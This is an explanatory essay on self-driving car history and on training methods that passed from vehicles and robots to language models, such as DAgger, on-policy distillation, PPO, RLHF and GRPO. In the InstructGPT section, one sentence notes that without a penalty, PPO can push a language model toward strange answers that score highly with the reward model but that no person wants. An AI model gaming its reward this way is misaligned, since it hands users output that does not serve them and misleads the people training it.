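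With $5.5 million in prizes, DARPA brought a scattered field together, let the teams see that the problem was becoming solvable, and showed a very rich company whom to hire. Thrun's stronger claim, that self-driving cars would not exist without the agency's vision and leadership, is harder to defend. He had won its prize and built his career on the result, and he was writing for an article in praise of DARPA. Dickmanns's cars had driven long distances in real traffic a decade earlier without DARPA's money, and the Computer History Museum says that European researchers laid the groundwork.

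### Why engineers divided the driving

For a long time, engineers built driverless cars with four parts that worked in sequence. Suppose a cyclist is ahead of the car. Perception uses the sensor readings to identify the cyclist and estimate that she is 30 metres away and moving at 15 km/h. Prediction estimates that she will probably swing out around a parked van in two seconds. Planning decides to stay behind her, and control works out how hard to brake.

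Dividing driving software into separate parts is an older idea than the robotaxi companies. In the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a perception subsystem passed a model of the scene to a reasoning subsystem, which passed a path to a "pilot" that produced steering commands. Stanley's software also separated perception from planning and control. It had no part for predicting what other drivers would do because the desert course had no traffic, but the 2007 city race made prediction necessary.

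Engineers had good practical reasons for this division. If a car brakes too late, they can check whether the perception software failed to detect a cyclist or the planning software failed to respond to her, and fix that part. They can use machine learning to recognise objects, where hand-written rules work badly, while writing traffic laws as explicit rules. Each part also needs less training data than a single network that must learn the whole task from raw images.

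The disadvantage is that each part receives only what the previous one was designed to pass on. If perception reports only the cyclist's position and speed, the prediction part can't use the fact that she has just looked over her shoulder. Engineers can add that item to the report, but there will always be new cases that require more. The reports are also specific to driving, so a perception system that sorts the world into cars, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights has no category for household objects such as saucepans.

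Waymo writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that separate modules for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights became impossible to maintain at scale. The company has moved to fewer, larger models, with a separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

### Why each new city took work

A person who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive in Toronto the day she arrives. Waymo, by contrast, announced its plans for Toronto in 2026 and hopes to carry its first passengers there in 2028.

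Part of the work is making a detailed map before service begins and keeping it up to date. Waymo's cars store this map so that the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new or moving, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The next step is testing, which *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes as a sequence of closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. Regulators may also have to give their approval. California's motor vehicle department approved a larger operating area for Waymo in November 2025, and the company then had to ask a second state agency to approve its updated passenger safety plan.

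Conditions in a new city can also expose faults that did not appear in earlier ones. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets, a rare problem in Phoenix.

Some of this delay is due to caution and law, so not all of it is evidence that the software can't generalise. Expansion has also become much faster. Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) reports that the service area in Austin grew from 40 to 130 square miles in about a year. In late October 2026 Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five cities within about a week.

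### Robotaxis in late 2026

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That was about 50 million more than three months earlier. The company's first 10 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person behind the wheel, had taken ten years.

Waymo's service operated in 15 US cities in November. By the company's own count, it gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week in October (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). Waymo had expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026 (*2025 year in review*, 2025).

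No other American company publishes comparable figures. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include trips with a human supervisor. Baidu and other companies run driverless taxis in China.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets:

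| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, but the crash reports behind them are public, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has made an independent comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) excludes duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report to the police. It counts 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

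The advantage varied a lot from city to city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo also has not yet driven enough miles for a firm conclusion about deaths. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers covering Waymo's total distance might have had about three fatal crashes.

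Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, but the company's most serious trouble in 2026 was on freeways. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped the following May because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and on 6 November another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

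The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two more recalls on 19 November. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. The company changed its software in late 2025 after its cars had passed stopped buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the change, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

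Driverless cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still fail repeatedly in situations that most people handle easily. Closed lanes and stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving, so mistakes there barely change the average. But those mistakes put children and road workers at risk, and regulators reasonably judge them separately. Waymo's vehicles drive without supervision under certain conditions, which is Level 4 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering association. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves under all conditions, don't yet exist.

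### Forty years of one job

Driving systems took on a broader task over these decades. VaMP kept its lane and passed slower cars on a motorway, while a Waymo taxi also has to obey traffic lights, give way to pedestrians and find a safe place to stop. The companies also applied their systems to trucks and delivery vehicles. But before the mid-2020s, none of the teams in this lineage adapted a driving system to another kind of work.

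We can't tell from the record whether the companies could have extended their systems beyond driving. Each part of the system was built around roads, which made this difficult, but the companies also had little reason to try. They had promised investors a taxi or a truck, and engineers who taught the car something else would have had less time for driving problems such as construction zones.

By 2026, at least one technology had clearly moved in the opposite direction, from general-purpose AI to driverless cars. Waymo uses vision-language models to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision.

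## Training methods that passed from vehicles and robots to language models

Vision-language models came to driverless cars from general-purpose AI, but two methods that developers now use to train large language models came from work on vehicles and robots. The first, whose history starts with ALVINN, corrects a policy in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The second, which researchers at Berkeley developed largely on simulated robots, limits how far one round of reinforcement learning can change a policy. A large language model writes text by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

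### Why a policy that copies an expert drifts

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy only on recordings of the expert. Suppose the expert drives a van and keeps to the middle of the lane, so every picture in the recording shows the road from there. A network trained on these pictures will eventually steer slightly wrong and put the van 30 centimetres too far to the right. The camera picture now differs a little from everything in the recording, so the next steering angle is more likely to be wrong too. That error takes the van to 60 centimetres, where the picture is even less familiar.

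When a network learns to drive by imitation, its mistakes change the images it sees next, whereas misreading one patient's X-ray doesn't change the next patient's. Bagnell, who works on robot learning at Carnegie Mellon, treats this as the main difference between imitation and ordinary supervised learning in *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015). He calls ALVINN the seminal work in the field.

### ALVINN's shifted images

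In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described a problem he met when he began training ALVINN on recordings of a human driver. The driver stayed in the middle of the road, so the recordings had no examples of steering back to the middle after drifting away.

Pomerleau made the missing examples in software. From each camera picture, his program produced 14 more, showing the road as the camera would have recorded it if the van had been up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The version in his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* only shifted the picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in 25-centimetre steps.

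Each new picture also needed a steering direction. The program took the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead, and worked out how to steer there from the shifted position. Suppose the driver is going straight and the point is 20 metres away. From one metre further right, the same point lies about 3 degrees to the left, so the correct direction for that picture is a slight left turn.

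In each round, the original picture and its 14 copies replaced 15 older pictures in a store of 200. The program kept this store varied so that a long straight stretch wouldn't erase what the network had learned about bends. The network could steer by itself after about 50 rounds, which took five minutes with a person driving at 4 miles per hour. DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office paid for the work.

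The method worked because Pomerleau knew where the camera was relative to the ground and could use geometry to calculate both the shifted picture and the right response to it. No such calculation gives the best way to continue a sentence after a wrong word, so for text an expert has to supply the correction.

### How fast the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the drift can get. Suppose a run has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In situations from the expert's recordings, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability *e*. In the worst case, one wrong action ruins every step from then on. An error at the first step then costs up to *T*, one at the second step up to *T* − 1, and so on. Lecture slides from CMU, Carnegie Mellon University, add these up in outline:

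expected extra cost ≤ *e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2 ≤ *T*²*e*

For *T* = 100 and *e* = 0.001, the sum is 5.05 and the simpler bound, *T*²*e*, is 10. If an error had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be *Te*, or 0.1. ALVINN processed 25 pictures per second, so 100 steps take four seconds of driving. At 1,000 steps, *T*²*e* is 1,000, so the bound allows for failure at every step.

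This is a worst case. Many errors in practice do less damage, but real problems can come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from 2006 in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous outputs. The paper's formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps when *e* is 0.001.

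The growth can be much slower if the expert also labels the situations that the policy reaches. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the first of a series of runs, the expert makes all *T* decisions. The policy then makes the first decision in the next run, the first two in the run after that, and so on until it makes all of them. Each change adds at most *u* × *e* on average, so together they add at most *uTe*. If *u* is 1, this is 0.1 for the numbers above, a hundredth of *T*²*e*.

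The improvement depends on whether an expert could recover from the error. If the policy steers the van into a river, even an excellent driver can't recover, so *u* is close to *T* and the bound is again about *T*²*e*. The error rate *e* is also defined differently in the second bound. There it is the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into, and keeping that at 0.001 may be harder.

### DAgger

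Ross and Bagnell's first solution was to train a separate policy for every step, which is hopeless for a drive with thousands of steps. Ross and colleagues replaced it with an algorithm that trains a single policy, which they named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert does the task. The program records each situation with the expert's action and trains a first policy on them.
2. The current policy does the task. The expert says what the right action would have been in each situation, but the policy stays in control.
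3. The program adds these situations and corrections to all the earlier data.
4. It trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, and the researchers keep the policy that performs best in tests.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road in step 2, the next collection contains pictures taken there, each with the expert's steering. Ross and colleagues also let the expert take control some of the time in early rounds, because the policy is still so poor that it would mostly collect useless situations.

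DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. The controller computed a steering value from a 25-by-19-pixel image five times a second. Each lap gave about 1,000 examples. With behaviour cloning, the kart fell off three or four times per lap, according to Bagnell. More laps from the human player didn't help, because they were all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen.

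In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could calculate the exact consequences of every move. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples that began right next to one. The policy sometimes failed to jump in time and then got stuck. DAgger's later rounds included many examples that began next to obstacles, and its best version covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

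The third test was handwriting recognition, in which a program read words one letter at a time and used its guess for each letter to help with the next. Reading each letter separately gave an accuracy of 82%. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is small, but the task has the same structure as generating text with a language model, where each new word depends on the words the model has already produced.

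Bagnell also describes a real drone that learned with DAgger to fly between trees almost as well as a human pilot. It sometimes dodged a tree and then hit it sideways once the tree was out of view. More corrections wouldn't fix that, because the policy had no memory and so couldn't account for the hidden tree.

### From driving to writing

During pretraining, a language model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, so all the earlier tokens are correct. When the model writes by itself, it predicts each token from its own earlier ones, including any mistakes, and it repeats this step 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

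In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Samy Bengio and three colleagues at Google tried to reduce the mismatch between how a network is trained and how it is used. During training, their program randomly gave the network either the correct previous word or the network's own guess as its next input, with mostly correct words at first and more guesses later. In a photo-captioning test, this raised the score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6.

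Scheduled sampling lacks the expert in step 2 of DAgger, so nobody shows the network how a good writer would continue from the words it has already written. Suppose the caption in the data is "a dog runs on the beach" and the network has written "a dog on". The training target for the fourth word is still "on", so the network learns to write "a dog on on". Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2015 that this makes the training objective inconsistent.

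Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. Ordinarily the student learns from texts that the teacher or a person wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the method for current language models, though a method from 2020 had already mixed the student's own texts with fixed ones.

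The teacher's grade comes from comparing two probabilities. At each token, the penalty is

log(student's probability for the token) − log(teacher's probability for the token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If both gave it 0.5, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's texts is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Agarwal and colleagues tested it along with several other measures and found that the best choice varied with the task. Reverse KL suits small students because it steers them towards a few things the teacher would probably write. The more common forward KL pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, which can lead a small model to produce text the teacher would almost never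 write.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) illustrates the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. Grading by the teacher model's probabilities heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written.

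DAgger arguably suits language models better than it suits cars. With a car, a person has to label the right steering angle for every lap without feeling the vehicle respond, and someone has to let a half-trained policy drive a real car. With a language model, a teacher model can grade thousands of texts, and the student model's mistakes can't cause a crash.

### Results and credits

Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion weights and students with 77 million to 800 million. On-policy distillation improved the students over their starting points 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. The gain on broad tests was only one or two percentage points.

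Alibaba's Qwen team reported a much larger test in 2025. It started from a small model that had already learned from a teacher's texts, then compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines reproduces the figures:

| Training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Hours of graphics-processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
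| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The difference in training hours is more impressive than the difference in score, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and 6.8 points are worth about two of them. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. Distillation uses little compute to copy a capability that a larger model has already learned.

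Thinking Machines then ran its own version, which raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 questions. The company extrapolated from other results to estimate that ordinary distillation would have needed about two million questions and 9 to 30 times as much computation. It sells access to the training service it used.

By 2026 developers were also using the method to combine several models of similar size. *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026*, by VESSL AI, a company that sells computing for AI, quotes the developers' technical reports. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and used them as teachers for DeepSeek-V4. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on all the subjects at once. Kuaishou used 13 teachers for Keye-VL-2.0, which also handles images and video. In a comparison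 by Xiaomi's researchers, a model distilled from specialists scored 0.937, and one made by averaging the specialists' weights scored 0.857.

Citations, as well as resemblance, support the link to vehicles. Agarwal and colleagues cite Pomerleau, and Ross and Bagnell, for the mismatch between training and use. They describe distillation as imitation learning with an expert one can question, and they credit DAgger's approach for their solution. Thinking Machines also names DAgger as an inspiration. *Flash-OPD*, *Teacher Should Think Ahead* and *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, all from 2026, list the DAgger paper among their references. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, also from 2026, list work by the researchers who introduced scheduled sampling. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation of their design is much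 better evidence of the link than an entry in a reference list.

### The case for plain imitation

Foster, Block and Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the error of plain imitation often doesn't grow with the square of a run's length. The bound *T*²*e* multiplies the chance that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a run, which is at most *Te*, by the loss from a departure, which is at most *T*. Foster and colleagues instead estimate the chance of a departure directly, using the number of complete recordings in the training data, and show that it need not rise with the length of a run.

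If the training data is good enough that the policy departs from the expert in only 1% of runs, the expected cost is at most 1 for runs of 100 steps and 10 for runs of 1,000. This limit grows in proportion to the run length, *T*. If the whole run counts as one success or failure, with a total cost of at most 1, the limit is 0.01 for runs of any length.

The result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. Developers of language models already use this loss. The policy must also be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and the set of policies that training chooses from must not become more complicated as runs get longer. Under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections brings no general advantage, though it can still help on particular problems.

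The weak point in the argument of Foster and colleagues is its requirement of exact representation, a kind of assumption Bagnell had already called "generally far too strict". The assumption is least plausible in distillation, where the student may have a tenth of the teacher's weights or fewer. Agarwal and colleagues give the student's limited capacity as one reason for their method. The argument is much stronger for a large network with plenty of human recordings, and there collecting more recordings may be a better use of money than arranging corrections.

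KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving policy that did well on six benchmarks after learning only by imitation, from about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Human drivers mostly keep their current speed, so a network can predict recorded driving well by doing the same, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To prevent this, KE:SAI first trained the network to interpret the camera images and only later gave it the car's speed. A policy with this fault makes few errors on recordings of human driving but many on the road, and adding similar data, however much, may not fix it.

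Researchers could probably have discovered all this without a van. Ross and colleagues took the idea of treating handwriting as imitation from SEARN, a 2009 method for predicting sequences such as the grammatical labels of words, and the 2006 example with 4.7 mistakes didn't involve vehicles either. Researchers working on text were encountering the same problem independently. Driving did make the problem obvious early, because the van would drift off the road, and Pomerleau had a remedy by 1990. Robotics also produced the algorithm that people later adapted. Agarwal and colleagues observe that such methods were popular in robotics but that developers of language models rarely used them for distillation, so the idea didn't spread quickly between the two fields.

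### Small steps for simulated robots

Imitation can't easily make a policy better than the expert it copies. Reinforcement learning can, but it is unstable. For example, a simulated one-legged robot that has learned to hop a little might have its policy changed drastically by an update based on a few lucky jumps. If it then falls over immediately on every attempt, its next batch of experience contains only falls, which makes it hard to relearn hopping. Supervised learning doesn't have this problem because a bad update leaves the training data intact.

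*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), a 2015 paper by John Schulman and four colleagues at Berkeley, limits how much a policy can change in one update. For each action the policy has tried, let *A* be its advantage, meaning how much better the result was than the policy's average from that situation. Let *r* be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. TRPO looks for the new policy that maximizes the average of *r* × *A*, which makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. It searches only within the trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old one stays below a limit.

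The team used a limit of 0.01, which allows a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability to raise the probability of one choice to about 57% in a single update. Raising it to 60% would give a divergence of about 0.02, exceeding the limit. After each update, the policy collects new experience, and the limit applies to the next change from the updated policy.

Researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) to train robots with simple bodies to swim, hop and walk in a physics simulator. None of these robots did practical work. The researchers also used TRPO to train programs to play Atari games from the screen image.

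TRPO needs a complicated calculation to stay inside the trust region. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the limit with a simpler rule known as PPO. For each action, PPO maximises

the smaller of *r* × *A* and clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*

where "clip" replaces any *r* below 0.8 with 0.8 and any *r* above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose an action turned out well and the old policy chose it 10% of the time. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 12%, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. For an action that turned out badly, the incentive ends at 8%. The policy can still move further, because changes for one action affect others, but training no longer pushes it there. Any programmer with ordinary neural-network software can implement this in a few lines. OpenAI tested it mainly on simulated robots, including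 a humanoid that had to run towards a target, and on 49 Atari games.

### Human preferences and InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave one solution an early test on simulated robots. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a robot and asked which was better. They then trained a second network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for TRPO. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated hopping robot could do a backflip, for which the team had no reward formula.

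OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the result, InstructGPT, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. The work had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This is behaviour cloning.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A separate reward model learned to predict their rankings.
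3. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the language model to score higher.

In the third stage, the policy is the language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token. A penalty kept the model close to its state after the first stage, because the reward model gives sensible scores only for text similar to its training examples. Without the penalty, PPO can train the model to give strange answers that score highly but that no person would want.

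The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result shows an improvement in following requests, not in knowledge or reasoning, which came mostly from pretraining. OpenAI used almost the same procedure for the first version of ChatGPT later in 2022.

Schulman was the first author of the TRPO and PPO papers and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper. Because he worked at OpenAI when it began to train language models with PPO, it's hard to separate the effect of the published method from the effect of employing its inventor.

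### GRPO and current practice

PPO calculates an action's advantage relative to an expected result, and it normally trains another network, often as large as the language model, to estimate that result. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant that keeps PPO's clipping but removes this extra network. The model answers the same question many times, and the group's average reward serves as the expected result.

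Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which therefore doesn't indicate where a wrong answer made its mistake. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

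GRPO raised DeepSeekMath's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. In 2025, DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Xiaomi has since brought the method back to vehicles, using it in the last training stage of *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a model for driving and robotics.

As of late 2026, the leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so the evidence on current practice comes mainly from open models. VESSL AI describes a common pattern: developers train specialist models by reinforcement learning, often with GRPO or something similar, and then merge them by on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning on many subjects at once is also still common. Zhipu uses distillation slightly differently for GLM-5, with the model's own earlier versions as teachers, to recover skills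 it lost in later training.

Reinforcement learning for language models often penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, as InstructGPT's training did. Thinking Machines points out that replacing that earlier version with a teacher turns the reinforcement learning program into one for on-policy distillation, sometimes by changing a single line.

### How far the robots were needed

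TRPO builds on theory from 2002, when Kakade and Langford showed that a policy improves reliably if each update changes it only a little. They had no particular machine in mind, and TRPO made the idea work for neural networks with thousands of weights. Simulated robots were a convenient test because they are cheap, they never break, and a fall is easy to recognise. The TRPO and PPO papers also used Atari games as tests. The researchers could probably have developed the methods on games alone, although games with a few buttons are a poor test of the continuous movements that a robot's joints require.

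These robots also had no practical use, so TRPO and PPO are good evidence that robotics research can supply a method for general-purpose AI, but weaker evidence that building an applied system does. ALVINN, which steered a real van, is a better example of an applied system doing so.

Language models may not have needed PPO in particular, either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained language models on human preferences without reinforcement learning, and many developers adopted their method because it was simpler. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that variants of REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm than PPO from 1992, did better than PPO at training on human preferences. They argue that a pretrained language model is already a good policy, so the wild updates that can ruin a policy learning to hop from scratch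 are much less of a danger. PPO probably let OpenAI produce InstructGPT sooner because it was well tested and available, but given these alternatives, language models would probably have been trained on human preferences before long without it.

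## Whether training on driving improves other skills

When OpenAI used PPO on language models, it reused a training method but none of the skills, such as hopping, that robots had learned with it. Whether learning to drive makes a network better at other tasks, such as picking up a cup, is a separate question. Since 2024, a few groups have tested this by training networks with and without driving data.

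### One policy for arms, small robots and cars

In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024), Yang, Glossop and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and Google DeepMind trained a single policy on 18 datasets. Some came from robot arms, some from small wheeled and legged robots, and one from cars on public roads.

When a camera moves, its picture changes in the same way whether the camera is behind a car's windscreen or on a robot arm's wrist. If the camera moves left, for example, the scene shifts right. Yang and colleagues therefore gave every machine the same task. The policy receives the current picture and a picture of the goal, and it outputs movements that should bring the machine to the goal.

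The training data also matched the robots' movements by camera view. A wheeled robot moves toward what its camera sees by driving forward, while an arm whose wrist camera faces the table does so by reaching down, so "forward" for the wheeled robot corresponded to "down" for the arm. Half of the training examples came from arms and half from machines that travel.

The team did not have to record demonstrations on the travelling robots, but it had to record 400 on its own robot arms, which took eight hours. It needed these because a policy trained only on other laboratories' arms could not be expected to work on a new one.

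The test consisted of five tabletop tasks, such as picking the right object out of five or taking something from a shelf. The policy trained on all the data succeeded 71% of the time on average, and the paper reports a 20% advantage over a policy trained only on data from robot arms. The largest gain came with unfamiliar objects, where the arms-only policy picked up the correct one in 20% of trials and a policy also trained on data from small mobile robots did so in 55%.

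The team then removed the goal picture and counted a grasp of any object as a success. The scores were 40% and 45%. The policy had apparently learned from the travelling robots' data how to judge where the arm was in relation to the goal, but little about grasping. A robot finding its way down a corridor also has to judge its position in relation to a goal.

Most of this gain can't be credited to driving, because most of the travelling robots were not cars. When road driving was added to the training data, the success rate on new objects stayed at 55%, 2.75 times that of the arms-only policy. Yang and colleagues also measured how closely the network's internal features tracked the remaining distance to the goal, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding small robots to the arms-only data raised this score from 0.703 to 0.735 for new objects and from 0.614 to 0.648 for the shelf task.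 Adding road driving as well changed the scores only slightly, to 0.740 and 0.644.

Recordings from offices and pavements helped the arm, but those from forest trails and off-road vehicles didn't. Yang and colleagues suspect that indoor scenes help because, like tabletops, they contain sharp corners and objects with clear edges.

The paper also tests the reverse by adding arm data to the training of the travelling robots. Success rose by 5–7% on average, which the paper acknowledges may be chance variation between runs. On three ground robots, the policy trained on all the data beat the navigation-only policy by 12%, 7% and 1%. The policy trained without road-driving data seems to have beaten the navigation-only policy by 7%, 15% and 17%, though the paper's wording is imprecise. These differences don't show that driving data helped, and they are too noisy to show that it hurt.

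At 50 demonstrations an hour, the team could also have doubled its own arm data in one more working day. That might have helped more than any amount of driving data from corridors.

### Xiaomi's four mixtures

*MiMo-Embodied* describes an attempt by Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, to build one vision-language model, with 7 billion weights, for both driving and household robots. The robot tasks include pointing to where a hand should grip a spoon, answering questions about where things are, and choosing the next step of a job. The driving tasks include judging whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

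Xiaomi trained versions of the same starting model on different data and compared their average scores:

| Training data | Where to grasp or place things | Spatial questions | Planning | All robot tasks | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot tasks only | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
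| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on driving alone made the model worse at robot tasks, by 3.2 points on average. Almost all of the loss was in knowing where to grasp or place objects, which fell by 12.4 points, while scores on spatial questions rose by a point. This is roughly what one would expect, since driving requires knowing where objects are but not picking them up.

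Training on robot tasks alone did not improve driving either. The resulting model scored slightly lower on driving than the starting model, although the report's text describes it as strong in both domains.

The mixed version, trained on both driving and robot tasks, scored 1.8 points higher on robot tasks than the version trained on robot tasks alone, with most of the gain in planning. It scored 2.2 points lower on driving than the driving-only version. Xiaomi says it kept the amount of training about equal. If that applies to the single-domain versions too, the robot score rose even though driving examples replaced some robot examples. That would be a small positive transfer from driving, but without repeated runs it is hard to know whether the 1.8-point gain is more than chance.

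The staged version did best by a wide margin (the text gives its averages as 62.4 and 63.3, slightly below the table's). Xiaomi trained it first on robot tasks, then on driving with some robot data mixed in, then on examples with written-out reasoning, and finally with a round of reinforcement learning using GRPO. The last two stages could have improved a model with no driving training too, but Xiaomi's comparison doesn't include a model that had those stages without the driving. The 6.3-point lead over robot-only training therefore can't be attributed to driving, and these figures are not enough to support the claim of "strong positive transfer" between the two domains in the report's abstract.

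### Mixing, forgetting and merging

Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *ACE-Brain-0*, covering four domains: spatial questions (mostly about indoor scenes), driving, drones and robot tasks. They started from Qwen3-VL, an openly available 8-billion-weight vision-language model from Alibaba.

The first experiment tested whether training on spatial questions, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture are or which is to the left of the other, prepares a model well for everything else. The starting model scored 47.0 on driving. Training it on driving alone raised the score to 58.1, and training it on spatial questions first and then driving raised it to 72.6. The paper's table lists the latter gain as 25.6 points, but the text gives 19.3, which doesn't match the scores.

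Drones showed the same pattern. The starting model scored 37.8, which rose to 48.8 after drone training and to 54.3 when the model trained on spatial questions first. On robot tasks, direct training lowered the score from 52.7 to 50.8, but training on spatial questions first raised it to 58.1.

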